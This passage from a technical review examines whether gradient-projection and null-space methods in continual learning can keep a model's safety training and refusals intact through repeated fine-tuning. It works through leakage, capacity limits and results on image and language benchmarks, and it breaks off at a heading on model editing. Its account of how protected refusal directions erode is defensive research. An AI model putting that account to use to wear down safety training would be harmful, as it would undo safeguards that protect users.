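The three-input layer from the earlier example, with W = (1, 2, 0), shows how this can happen even when a free direction remains. The new task requires the old outputs of 1 and 3 on the inputs (−1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), but the layer gives −1 and −3. The third weight is free to change, but both new inputs have a zero in the third position, so changing it doesn't affect either output.

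In a single linear layer, no weights could solve both of these tasks, so the only way to keep the old one is to block the new one. A deep network might be able to learn both. Most nonlinear functions treat a vector and its negative differently, so later layers could receive the new task's inputs in new directions and learn the task there. Lin and colleagues' argument assumes that the old and new inputs span the same subspace in every layer. When that is true, the model can't learn the new task, whatever its labels are.

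Some customers of a fine-tuning service, such as a poison-control center or a computer security firm, have legitimate data that look a lot like harmful requests. A model that protects the directions used by its safety prompts would probably learn least from these customers' data.

### What each relaxation gives up

When free directions run out, the risk to safety comes from what the trainer does to restore learning, not from the shortage itself. Researchers have found several methods, and each allows some change that strict projection would have blocked.

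TRGP reuses old directions. For each layer, the trainer measures how much of the new task's gradient lies in each old task's subspace. An old task counts as related if the share is large enough (at least half the gradient's length in the main tests), and the trainer keeps up to two related tasks per layer. If the columns of B are the basis of a related task's subspace, training learns a small square matrix Q, and the new task runs with

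W + WB(Q − I)Bᵀ

in place of W. The stored W still changes only in the free directions. In the reversed-sign example, Q = −I gives the new task weights of (−1, −2, 0), which solve it, and the old task keeps (1, 2, 0).

TRGP scored 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher than GPM on four image benchmarks, and Lin and colleagues found that most of the gain came on the harder tasks. But Q belongs to one task, so the system has to identify which task each input comes from. This is a serious problem for safety because a customer's chat model receives ordinary and harmful requests in the same conversation and would use the customer's Q for both. If the trainer had treated safety as a related task, that Q would change the layer's outputs on the inputs the projection was meant to protect. The trainer could bar TRGP from reusing the safety directions, but then TRGP wouldn't help with data that overlap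 with those directions.

Scaled gradient projection keeps one set of weights for everything and weakens the constraint instead. It replaces the gradient G with

G − GMΛMᵀ,

where M holds the protected directions and Λ is a diagonal matrix with a number between 0 and 1 for each of them. A 1 blocks a direction completely, and 0.9 lets a tenth of the gradient through. Directions that hold more of the old inputs' energy get numbers closer to 1.

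This slows changes along protected directions instead of blocking them. If the gradient stays the same, ten steps at a tenth of the strength move the weights as far as one unprotected step, so a long fine-tuning run can still do the damage. With Adam, even the slowdown may disappear, as Hu and colleagues showed for partial projection. The directions that old inputs use least also get the weakest protection, and an unusual safety prompt may depend on them.

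*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) also varies the strength of the constraint. Its free subspace is a low-rank approximation of what the previous null space and the newly computed one have in common.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SplitLoRA*, keep a hard boundary but choose its position separately for each layer and task. They average the gradients of the earlier tasks, apply SVD to the result, and let the new adapter use only the k weakest directions. Before task t, they choose the k that minimizes

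(t − 1)ε(k) − αk/d,

where ε(k) is the share of the sum of all singular values that belongs to those k directions. The first term estimates the harm to the t − 1 earlier tasks, and the second estimates the room for learning. The constant α, usually 20, sets the exchange rate between them.

By this formula, SplitLoRA frees a direction when its singular value is less than α/(t − 1) times the layer's average. For task 2, the cutoff is 20 times the average. In a layer 768 wide, at most 38 directions can be that strong, so at least 730 are free. By task 21, the cutoff has dropped to the average. If safety training is task 1, its protection is therefore loosest during task 2. The rule gets stricter later, but by task 21 the safety gradient is only a twentieth of the average gradient that the trainer protects.

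The rule works well for ordinary continual learning. On a set of 200 image classes split into five tasks, SplitLoRA finished with 81.9% accuracy and InfLoRA, which uses a fixed energy threshold, with 79.8%. With the same classes split into 20 tasks, they scored 78.8% and 73.8%. The larger gap with 20 tasks is consistent with the idea that a fixed threshold reduces accuracy more as tasks accumulate, although the two methods also differ in how they build their adapters.

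Qiu and colleagues also varied α from 1 to 30. On 20 tasks, final accuracy varied by at most one percentage point, but a larger α generally meant more forgetting and better learning of new tasks. Average accuracy doesn't show this tradeoff, and a trainer who cares about safety wouldn't weigh the two equally. Qiu and colleagues concede that holding α constant is a simplification, because the ratio it represents changes during training.

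Giving the new task more directions can also increase forgetting. *OrthoSkillVLA* (2026) trains a robot-control model on a sequence of skills. Raising the adapter rank from 64 to 96 barely improved the learning of new skills, from 0.94 to 0.95 on the paper's scale, but it raised the forgetting score from 0.13 to 0.29 and lowered the final success rate from 83.5% to 74.1%. The paper attributes this to noisy or weakly constrained updates in the extra, low-energy directions. If that is right, some free directions are not safe to use, and a model can run out of safe ones well before it has used every free direction.

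### Why NuSA-CL still has directions left

The main evidence against the d/r count comes from *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (Jo and Kim, 2025). Jo and Kim trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 50 tasks in a row, and the number of directions their method counts as free barely fell. The method, NuSA-CL, stores nothing from old tasks.

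Before each task, NuSA-CL applies SVD to the model's current weights, W = UΣVᵀ. The strongest directions that together hold 95% of the squared singular values count as occupied. The rest form a low-energy region, with output directions Uₙ and input directions Vₙ. The update is

ΔW = UₙMVₙᵀ,

and training changes only the small matrix M, which was at most 128 by 128 in the main tests. The trainer then adds the update to W and repeats the whole procedure for the next task.

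Jo and Kim tracked the size of the low-energy region over a sequence of 11 image datasets. In the output projections of CLIP's image encoder, which are 768 wide, it averaged 320.6 directions before training and 313.6 after ten tasks. They describe these layers as the most saturated, but they report fewer directions left in the text encoder's output projections, 193.3 out of 512. Both counts exceed the 128 directions an update needs. If the image layers kept losing seven directions every ten tasks, they would run out after about 450 more tasks.

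NuSA-CL's accuracy is also good. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, it finished at 71.85% after 50 steps of two classes each, compared with 65.94% for CLIP without further training and 18.89% for ordinary fine-tuning. When the same classes were split into ten steps, NuSA-CL reached 74.51%.

So a model of fixed size can go through 50 rounds of constrained training without collapsing, but the later rounds may still have changed what the model learned in earlier ones. A direction v has low energy in the weights if Wv is small, meaning the layer currently responds weakly to it. Old inputs can still have a large component along v. In that case v is not in their null space, and updating the weights along v changes the layer's output on those inputs.

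Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weight matrix has 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second direction holds about 0.1% of the squared singular values, so NuSA-CL would treat it as free. An old input of (1, 10) gives the output (3, 1), but if the new task raises the 0.1 to 0.3, that output becomes (3, 3). An input-based method would have protected the second direction, because the old input lies mostly along it. Pham and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their small singular values from the layer's inputs.

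NuSA-CL must also reuse directions. In the CIFAR-100 runs, each update could use up to 256 directions, and the layers are at most 768 wide, so 50 updates can't all have used different ones. Yet the low-energy region in the image encoder's output projections only shrank from 320.6 directions to 320.3 over 49 steps. The count stays steady because directions are classed as low-energy relative to the matrix's total energy, and a small update hardly changes which ones qualify. The next task can then write over the directions that earlier tasks used.

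Accuracy on individual tasks did fall. The first task in the sequence of 11 datasets was identifying aircraft. Training on it raised CLIP's accuracy from 24.3% to 49.7%, but by the end of the sequence accuracy had fallen to 35.0%. More than half of the gain was lost while hundreds of directions were still "free". Accuracy fell much less on most of the other datasets. On satellite images, for example, it dropped from 97.0% to 96.2%.

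Training in the low-energy region still causes less forgetting than the alternatives. With 128 directions per update, forgetting was 2.6% in the lowest-energy directions, 4.4% in the highest-energy ones and 4.6% in random ones. With 256, the lowest-energy directions had almost no advantage over the highest-energy ones (5.1% against 5.4%). Jo and Kim note that their bounds limit how much the update overlaps with the existing weights, but are not a full guarantee about the model's outputs. They also leave open whether the region would fill up over much longer sequences of tasks.

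*What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) shows more directly that a model can lose knowledge even when its directions survive. The experiment added 36 dimensions to a language model and kept training it. At the end, all 36 were still present and independent of the original ones, but the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on one kind of text had risen from 28 to 481. In another condition, the researchers deliberately trained the model on a conflicting objective, and perplexity rose from 25.9 to 127 with the 36 dimensions again intact.

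### Protecting safety alone or protecting every task

The d/r limit applies when the trainer protects every task. Continual-learning researchers usually want that, but someone who only wants to preserve refusals may not need it. Suppose safety training uses 300 directions of a layer 4,096 wide and the trainer protects nothing else. The protected subspace then never grows, so every fine-tuning dataset has the same 3,796 free directions, though later datasets may overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones.

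Protecting the 300 directions still weakens the updates in every round. These directions are only 7% of the layer, but they could hold much more than 7% of the energy in a customer's data, because safety prompts and customer data are both ordinary text passing through the same model. If they held 80% of a new input's energy, a projected step would move the output only a fifth as far as an ordinary one. This effect doesn't build up over rounds, though, and a trainer would see it in the first one.

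The old limit applies again if the trainer also protects each new skill. A hospital that trains one model on radiology reports, then discharge letters, then billing codes probably wants to keep all three skills. If each skill needs 300 directions and none are already protected, the layer runs out of free directions during the 13th round after safety training. If half are already protected, it runs out during the 26th.

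The protected safety subspace can also grow when the trainer refreshes it by re-estimating it on the updated model. If the projection were exact, a refresh would change nothing. But the energy threshold lets some change through, so the inputs drift and the refreshed subspace differs from the old one. The trainer then has to decide what to do with the old directions.

One option is to discard the old directions at each refresh, which keeps the protected subspace at 300 directions, so capacity is not a problem. But the refresh protects the model as it is now, including any loss of safety so far. If each round raised the attack success rate by one percentage point, 20 rounds would raise it by 20 points, and the projection would never pull the model back toward its original behavior.

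The other option is to keep the old directions and add any new ones the refresh finds, as GPM does for a new task. If the stored directions still hold 95% of the safety prompts' energy, a refresh adds nothing. If each refresh adds 30 directions, the layer has room for 126 full rounds. If each adds 150, the layer fills as quickly as it would with a new half-shared skill in every round.

| What the trainer protects | Directions added per round | Free after 10 rounds | Free after 50 rounds | Round in which the layer fills |
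|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only, no refresh | 0 | 3,796 | 3,796 | Never |
| Safety only, small refreshes | 30 | 3,496 | 2,296 | 127 |
| Safety only, large refreshes | 150 | 2,296 | 0 | 26 |
| Safety and every skill, half shared | 150 | 2,296 | 0 | 26 |
| Safety and every skill, none shared | 300 | 796 | 0 | 13 |

The starting figure of 300 is illustrative, since the real number depends on the model, the layer, the calibration set and the energy threshold. A larger safety subspace would leave less room in every row. Expanding the calibration set as developers discover new kinds of harmful request would also leave less room, because each kind may add new directions.

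Many fine-tuning services may never reach the lower rows of the table. If each customer starts from a fresh copy of the same safety-trained model, each copy has its own 3,796 free directions, so adding customers doesn't reduce the number left in any one copy. The limit matters for a model that someone keeps updating in place, especially if they expect it to remember everything it has learned.

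## Interference that projection leaves between tasks

Exact projection keeps a layer's output the same on every input inside the protected subspace. Most real inputs lie partly outside it, so later training can change old behavior even in a layer with thousands of free directions.

### How small leaks add up

With a 95% energy threshold, up to 5% of the stored inputs' energy lies outside the protected subspace. Energy is squared length, so a typical stored input can have about 22% of its length outside (the square root of 0.05). Even with a 99% threshold, it can have 10% of its length outside. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) derives this limit and shows that one projected step can change a layer's output on an old input by at most the strength of the step times the length outside.

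For example, suppose a layer's weights preserve the length of every vector, and each new task's update changes the output by a tenth of the length of the input's component in the free directions. With a 95% threshold, one task then changes the output on a typical old input by 2.2%. If ten tasks all change the output in the same direction, the total change is 22%. If the directions are random, the changes partly cancel and the total is about √10 times a single change, or 7%. With a 99% threshold, the totals are 10% and 3%.

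The old task's loss rises faster than the outputs move. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, analyzes a model with frozen features, in which only a final linear layer learns. If the model has fully learned old task A, a total weight change Δ raises its loss by exactly

½ ΔᵀΣ_AΔ,

where the matrix Σ_A records how strongly the old inputs use each direction. Doubling Δ quadruples the damage. Ten equal changes in the same direction therefore do 100 times as much damage as one, while ten random changes do about 10 times as much.

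Published upper bounds on forgetting also grow with every task. Jo and Kim derive one for NuSA-CL that has a separate term for each update. *FedProTIP* (Cha, Chen and Vikalo, 2025) derives another for a model that many devices train together without sharing their data. Each later task adds one term proportional to the leakage and another proportional to the square of the step size, so the second remains even if nothing leaks. These bounds describe worst cases, and measured forgetting can grow more slowly. When Cha and colleagues split one image collection into 5, 10 and 20 tasks, average forgetting with projection alone was 6.3, 8.8 and 10.4 points. The longer sequences also had smaller tasks, so the number of tasks isn't the only difference.

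Projection can leave little interference in a favorable setting. Hu and Zhou trained LLaVA-v1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, on eight tasks in a row. They froze the language model and used projection with a 99% threshold to protect the small network that feeds image features into it. Average accuracy was 68.05% right after each task and 67.48% at the end, a loss of 0.57 points. Without projection, the model learned the tasks slightly better (69.01%) but lost 4.15 points by the end. Each task also had its own prompt-generating module, which they froze after training on that task, so there were few shared parameters for later tasks to change.

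Because the threshold applies to the stored inputs as a group, some inputs can have far more of their energy outside the protected subspace than the average. If all the inputs have the same length, a 95% threshold allows one in ten to have half its energy outside. A large component shared by every input can also hide poor coverage of the differences between them. If that component holds 90% of the energy, the trainer can reach 95% by protecting it and half of the rest, but half of the energy that distinguishes one prompt from another is then unprotected. Measuring coverage again after subtracting the average input would reveal the problem.

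Thresholds from different papers aren't directly comparable. Cha and colleagues add up singular values instead of their squares, so a 95% threshold on their scale leaves less than 5% of the energy outside the retained subspace.

### Inputs the trainer never stored

Even a perfect score on the stored inputs is weak evidence of performance on other inputs. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) states that, in methods that store gradients, a projected step leaves an old task's loss unchanged to first order if that task's gradient is a combination of the stored ones. This is not guaranteed for other old tasks.

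Suppose refusals use 400 directions in a layer equally, and the calibration set covers 300 of them. A new harmful request that uses all 400 equally has a quarter of its energy, and so half its length, outside the protected subspace. The trainer would still measure 100% coverage on the calibration set. To find the gap, the trainer could leave some safety prompts out of the calibration set and measure how much of those prompts' energy falls inside the protected subspace. Leaving out whole categories of harm is a harder test than leaving out random prompts, which probably resemble the ones that remain.

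Farajtabar and colleagues attribute some of the forgetting in Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) to storing only some of the gradients from earlier tasks. In their digit experiments, storing more than 200 gradients per task brought diminishing returns. Harmful requests vary far more than handwritten digits, so covering them may require storing more gradients.

### When stored gradients go out of date

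OGD also relies on gradients that are accurate only near the old weights. Farajtabar and colleagues acknowledge that OGD and every other method they tried fail badly when tasks are very dissimilar, such as upright digits followed by digits rotated by more than 90 degrees. OGD is also sensitive to the learning rate. At high rates it sometimes does worse than A-GEM, the simpler method that trims a new gradient only when it conflicts with the gradients of stored examples.

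The two failures probably have a common cause, since very different tasks and large steps both move the weights far from where the trainer computed the stored gradients. Rotation adds a problem that no projection can fix, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 and the network can't give one image two labels.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, later proved a strong result under ideal conditions. However many tasks follow, the network's output stays exactly the same on every old example whose gradient is in memory. The proof assumes a near-linear training regime, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, in which

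f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

Here f(x; w) is the network's output on x at weights w, and w₀ is the starting point. In this regime the gradients stay constant during training, so the stored ones remain accurate. Networks approach this regime as their layers become infinitely wide.

Assuming unlimited memory, Bennani and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error on unseen examples. The bound for ordinary training contains a forgetting term that OGD removes, but both bounds contain another term that grows whenever a new task differs from what the model already does. So even with unlimited memory, the guarantee for unseen examples of an old task weakens as dissimilar tasks accumulate.

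They then tested OGD on ordinary networks, comparing it with a version that recomputes the gradients of stored examples after every task. Over 15 digit tasks with steadily increasing rotation, recomputing cut average forgetting from 17.8 points to 8.6, so out-of-date gradients seem to cause about half of the forgetting on these tasks. Recomputing made no real difference over 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100 (20.9 points against 21.6) or ten tasks of bird photographs (13.0 against 12.9).

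The last two tests had many more weights per training example, which brings a network closer to the near-linear regime. Bennani and colleagues conclude that the gradients barely changed in these tests. If so, something else must explain the 13 to 21 points of forgetting, most likely the examples missing from memory, since the theorem covers only stored examples. The same may be true of large language models, which have far more weights per fine-tuning example, although a high ratio alone doesn't make training near-linear.

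### Why updates find the sensitive directions

The overlap that projection leaves between new updates and old behavior may not be negligible, because training doesn't choose its directions at random. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, since the squared cosine between them averages one divided by the number of dimensions. Expecting little overlap for this reason is similar to the intuition of the researchers who in 1986 expected small weight changes to cancel out.

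In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how closely updates for a new task align with the directions in which an old task's loss curves upward most sharply. Nearly 10% of an update's squared length lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions, where a random update would have only 0.06%. They call this pattern adversarial alignment and found it in three types of network trained on two parts of CIFAR-100. It also appeared when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

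They express the alignment as a number α, which is the curvature an update meets divided by the average for random updates of the same length. If the old task is fully learned,

forgetting ≈ ½ × α × ‖Δ‖² × average curvature.

In the experiments, α was around 1,000, while random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting. The old task's gradient predicted little of the forgetting because it is close to zero once the task is learned. A method that cancels only the first-order change in the old loss therefore leaves most of the forgetting.

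The old task's weights align the new task's gradients with the directions to which the old task is most sensitive. Training on the old task tends to leave each weight matrix with a few strong directions and many weak ones. New inputs pass through these matrices before reaching a later layer. Suppose each layer doubles a vector's first coordinate and halves its second. An input of (1, 1) then reaches the fourth layer as (8, 0.125), with 99.98% of its energy in the first coordinate. The error signal passes back through the later layers, which concentrate it in the same way. Since the gradient is the error signal times the input, it falls in a small set of directions almost regardless of the new data. The old task is most sensitive in those same directions because its own inputs are strongest there and the later layers amplify any change.

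Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. They assume that the old inputs use all directions equally, that the new inputs are a random rotation of the old ones, and that the network has fully learned the old task under a penalty on large weights. At the first step of new training, α is then at least about

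(number of weights) / (2dr),

where d is the input width and r is an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of what the network learned. For four layers of width 784 and an effective rank of 10, the formula gives 157. For a single layer r equals d, so it gives only ½. This kind of alignment needs depth.

The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks, realistic new tasks or anything after the first step, so the evidence for those is experimental. Alignment stayed high over the first 80 steps that Peng and colleagues tracked. They expect it to weaken eventually, as the network learns new features and its weights use more directions.

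Standard projection removes the input directions that the old task uses strongly, which are the ones the earlier layers amplify. It doesn't change the error signal, so an update can still push a layer's output in the directions that later layers respond to most. With Adam-NSCL on CIFAR-100, α fell from around 1,000 to around 100. The remaining alignment is concentrated in the early layers, which the error signal reaches after passing back through almost the whole network.

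This is consistent with the proof that exact projection preserves old outputs. If ΔWx = 0 for every old input, the error signal's direction makes no difference. The direction matters when some input energy leaks, as it must in Peng and colleagues' linear model because the old inputs span every direction of the first layer. The earlier leakage example treated a 2.2% change in a layer's output the same in every direction. The effect on the model's answer can be much larger if the change is in the direction that later layers are most sensitive to.

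Random overlap is negligible in high dimensions, but the overlap that training produces may not be. Alignment with a sensitive direction makes each change more harmful, but the total across tasks also depends on the signs of the changes. If the signs are random, ten changes of similar size along one sensitive direction typically add up to about √10 times a single change. The total reaches the worst case of ten times only if all the signs agree.

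Peng and colleagues' remedy, backGP, projects on the output side as well. It collects the gradients of the old loss with respect to each layer's outputs and removes their main directions from new weight updates. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, Adam-NSCL with an added regularizer to help it learn lost 10.7 points of accuracy to forgetting, and adding backGP reduced that loss to 0.9. Accuracy right after each task fell from 93.1% to 91.2%, but final accuracy rose from 82.9% to 90.3%. The second projection needn't use much capacity. Protecting 300 directions on each side of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer would leave 86% of the possible directions of weight change available.

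The same experiments give a reason to distrust some low forgetting scores, which may be low partly because the method learned little. In its original test on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Adam-NSCL averaged 75.2% accuracy right after learning each task and later lost 1.6 points to forgetting. On a newer network, it averaged 86.2% and lost 9.2 points. The networks also differ in other ways that may contribute to the gap.

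Peng and colleagues trained all these networks from scratch, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a pretrained language model. It is also unknown whether refusals depend on a few sharp directions, as the image tasks did.

### What task similarity and order predict

Overlap between two tasks is harmful only if they require different things of the shared directions, in which case some loss is unavoidable. Störk shows that tasks whose requirements match can help each other.

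Suppose two tasks share one weight. The old task's loss is lowest when the weight is 1, the new task's loss is lowest when it is −1, and each loss is half the squared distance from that value. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new task moves the weight to −1, which raises the old task's loss to 2. Projection keeps the weight at 1, which leaves the new task's loss at 2. Setting the weight to 0 gives each task a loss of ½, but no value brings both losses to zero.

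With projection, similar inputs mainly predict difficulty in learning the new task. *BISECT* (2026) reports that natural images share so many dominant features that the directions left free by projection contain little of a new task's gradient. Damage to the old task depends on how much of the update leaks into directions that task uses and how far the weights move.

Bennani and colleagues measure dissimilarity starting from what the current model gets wrong on the new data, so a familiar subject can count as dissimilar if the customer wants very different answers. Subject matter alone is a poor guide, since Peng and colleagues found strong alignment between images and sentences. Training on a dataset that looks nothing like the safety prompts could still change the model along the directions that refusals depend on.

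Predictions made before training are also less reliable in deep networks, because training changes the features. Störk reports that the correlation between actual forgetting and the forgetting predicted from the old task's original curvature fell to about 0.4 at greater depths.

There is less evidence on the effect of task order. In Bennani and colleagues' theory, alternating between two dissimilar tasks gives a looser limit on error than finishing all the rounds of one before starting the other. They offer this result as an illustration and don't test it. It also seems to require that the model partly forgets each task before returning to it, since a task the model still performs perfectly adds nothing to the limit.

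A task's age has a clearer effect, because an older task goes through more later rounds of training and, with OGD, has older stored gradients. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a network on five digit tasks in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled in a different random way, so no later task was systematically closer to the first. After all five, accuracy with OGD was 79.5% on the first task, 88.9% on the second, 89.6% on the third, 91.8% on the fourth and 92.4% on the fifth. Training on all the tasks together gave 93.2% on the first. In a model that someone keeps updating, the developer's safety training is like that first task because it comes before every customer's dataset.

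## Results over long sequences of tasks and edits

A model's average accuracy can fall over a long sequence of tasks for three reasons. The model may forget old tasks. The constraint that protects those tasks may prevent the model from learning new ones well. Or ordinary training may reduce the network's ability to learn, with or without a constraint, a problem called loss of plasticity. Loosening the constraint helps only with the second of these.

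Papers on projection usually report the final accuracy averaged over all T tasks, along with forgetting, the average drop on every task but the last between the time the model learned it and the end. These two numbers are enough to work out how well the model did on each task when it had just learned it:

average accuracy when learned = final accuracy + forgetting × (T − 1)/T.

This is an average over the whole sequence, so it can't show whether results were worse on later tasks than on earlier ones. But it does separate forgetting from poor learning.

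### Gradient Projection Memory on 10 and 20 image tasks

Saha and colleagues tested Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) on two image collections in 2021. They split CIFAR-100 into 10 tasks of 10 classes each and trained a five-layer convolutional network. They split miniImageNet into 20 tasks of five classes each and trained a small version of ResNet-18, a deeper network. The table gives their results in percent. The "when learned" columns are calculated from the formula above and could be off by about half a point, because the paper rounds forgetting to whole points.

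| Method | CIFAR-100: final | Forgetting | When learned | miniImageNet: final | Forgetting | When learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.5 | 0 | 72.5 | 60.4 | 0 | 60.4 |
| HAT (masks that protect important neurons) | 72.1 | 0 | 72.1 | 59.8 | 3 | 62.6 |
| Replay | 71.7 | 6 | 77.1 | 58.9 | 7 | 65.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 68.8 | 2 | 70.6 | 52.0 | 12 | 63.4 |
| A-GEM | 64.0 | 15 | 77.5 | 57.2 | 12 | 68.6 |
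| OWM | 50.9 | 30 | 77.9 | – | – | – |
| Joint training on all tasks | 79.6 | – | – | 69.5 | – | – |

GPM had the best final accuracy of any sequential method on both collections because it kept what it learned. A-GEM, which has a looser constraint, initially learned the CIFAR-100 tasks about five points better than GPM and the miniImageNet tasks about eight points better, but it then lost more than that advantage through forgetting. Its accuracy on the miniImageNet tasks just after learning them was 68.6%, close to the 69.5% from joint training. So the constraint, rather than the network losing its ability to learn over 20 tasks, probably accounts for most of GPM's nine-point gap from joint training on miniImageNet.

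OWM, also a projection method, showed 30 points of forgetting, which Saha and colleagues take as a sign that it scales poorly to convolutional networks.

These tests were easier than they look. Each task had its own output layer, which the projection didn't constrain, and the tester used the layer for the task each image came from. On miniImageNet the network therefore chose among five classes instead of 100.

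Saha and colleagues also ran a test without telling the network which task each input came from. A small network with one shared output layer learned ten digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. GPM reached 93.9% accuracy with 3 points of forgetting. OWM reached 90.7% with 1 point, replay 87.2% with 11, and Orthogonal Gradient Descent 82.6% with 14, while joint training reached 96.7%. In a harder setting, where new classes keep arriving and one classifier must choose among all of them, GPM did worse than a method that replays generated data. Saha and colleagues believe that some replay is unavoidable in that setting. A chat model's situation is closer to these two tests than to the ones in the table, because nobody labels a request as a safety question before the model answers it.

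### Later tests under the same protocol

Lin and colleagues listed the same accuracies for GPM but reported forgetting of 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on miniImageNet, rather than zero. Their own method, TRGP, had forgetting of 0.9 and 0.5 points.

Pham and colleagues reran several methods in 2026 with five random seeds each, again with a separate output layer for each task. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, GPM finished at 71.6% accuracy with 0.3 points of forgetting. Scaled gradient projection, which is less strict, finished at 76.0% with 1.2 points. By the formula, its average accuracy just after learning each task was about 77.1%, compared with 71.9% for GPM. Accepting more forgetting in return for better learning looks like a very good trade if old and new tasks matter equally, but less so if the old task is safety.

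TRGP reached 75.2% with no measurable forgetting, so more learning doesn't always lead to more forgetting, at least when the network is given the identity of each task.

The miniImageNet results varied much more. GPM averaged 63.6% accuracy with 1.4 points of forgetting over the 20 tasks, but forgetting in individual runs ranged from 0.25 to 3.54 points, so someone who fine-tunes a model once may see much more or less forgetting than the average. Pham and colleagues' own method, NESS, finished at 63.7% with no forgetting on average. The best final accuracy, about 68.6%, came from a form of gradient projection that also blends training images and searches for solutions where small weight changes have less effect. Its higher accuracy may come more from better training than from better protection against forgetting.

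None of these sequences had more than 20 tasks. NuSA-CL was tested on a longer sequence, with 50 steps on CIFAR-100, but it started from a pretrained model.

### O-LoRA on language tasks

In 2023, *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* tested O-LoRA, which penalizes overlap between adapters, on the text model T5-large. The tests used short sequences drawn from five text-classification datasets and a longer sequence of 15 tasks with 1,000 training examples each. The table shows final accuracy in percent, averaged over three task orders.

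| Method | Short sequences | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter reused for every task | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| New adapter for each task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| LFPT5 (generates its own examples to replay) | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| Progressive Prompts (given the task at test time) | 75.1 | 77.9 |
| A separate model for each task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 80.0 | 76.5 |

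Most of O-LoRA's accuracy gain in the table appears to come from giving each task its own adapter and freezing the old ones, although O-LoRA is often cited as evidence that orthogonality prevents forgetting. On 15 tasks, the separate, frozen adapters raised accuracy from 1.6% to 61.2%, and the orthogonality penalty added another 8.4 points. The gain from the penalty is still useful, and it was 9.4 points on the short sequences.

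O-LoRA's accuracy was 4.2 points below joint training on the short sequences and 6.9 points below on the long one. O-LoRA probably didn't run out of unused directions. Even at rank 16, the highest reported, 15 adapters would occupy at most 240 of the 1,024 output directions in one of T5-large's attention matrices. The longer sequence also included different and possibly harder tasks, so length may not be the whole cause of the wider gap. The paper gives only final accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from forgetting and how much from poor learning.

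Progressive Prompts scored 8.3 points higher than O-LoRA on the 15 tasks, but it requires the task's identity at test time, which O-LoRA doesn't. The two methods differ in other ways, but one would expect roughly this advantage from supplying the task's identity. O-LoRA does need the boundaries between tasks to be marked during training.

The method also needs tuning. Its developers varied the strength of the penalty from 0.02 to 5 depending on the task and its place in the order. In the formula given in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025), the penalty has one term for each earlier adapter, so training on the fifteenth task has to balance 14 terms against that task's own loss. A company that doesn't know what dataset its customers will bring next couldn't choose these strengths in advance.

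Another result from the 2023 paper is more relevant to safety because it measures abilities the task sequence didn't train. The developers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca and then on one of the short sequences, and tested it on MMLU, which consists of four-choice exam questions. The model scored 37.5% before the sequence. Afterwards it scored 23.3% with one reused adapter, 28.6% with separate adapters and 33.6% with O-LoRA. Guessing gives 25%, so even with O-LoRA the model lost almost a third of its margin over chance.

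Researchers have continued to build on O-LoRA, as in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, but task sequences for language models remain short. The 2026 experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Hu and Zhou each used eight tasks. O-LoRA's developers acknowledged that using it on hundreds of tasks would need further investigation.

### AlphaEdit's null-space edits

Model editing has been tested over much longer sequences. It changes individual facts in a language model, such as who holds an office, without retraining the model, and some methods have applied thousands of edits in a row under a null-space constraint.

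The usual approach treats one weight matrix W in the middle of the model as a lookup table. When the model reads "the Eiffel Tower", the earlier layers produce an input vector k, called the key, and W turns it into a value Wk that carries information about the tower. To make the model place the tower in Rome, an editor works out which value v₁ would produce that answer and changes W so that the key k₁ gives v₁. A method called ROME does this by adding

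(v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁).

This fixes the chosen fact exactly, but it also changes the output for any other key that overlaps with k₁. Over thousands of edits these side effects build up.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) removes the part of each edit that would disturb a sample of knowledge worth keeping. If the columns of K₀ are the keys for that sample, the editor applies singular value decomposition to K₀K₀ᵀ and builds a projector P from the directions with almost no energy. Every update then has the form ΔP. Since PK₀ = 0, the update leaves the layer's outputs on the sampled keys unchanged, as *MuEdit* (2026) sets out. To choose Δ, the editor minimizes

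‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ are the keys and target values for the new facts and K_p holds the keys from earlier edits. The first term makes the new facts stick. The second discourages damage to earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small. The problem has an exact solution, so there are no gradient steps and no optimizer such as Adam to break the projection.

AlphaEdit therefore bans changes to the original sample but only penalizes changes to earlier edits. It calculates P once, at the start, so the protected subspace never grows. Protecting safety alone with no refresh is the same arrangement, so results over long sequences of edits are a good test of whether it is enough.

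### What happens after thousands of edits

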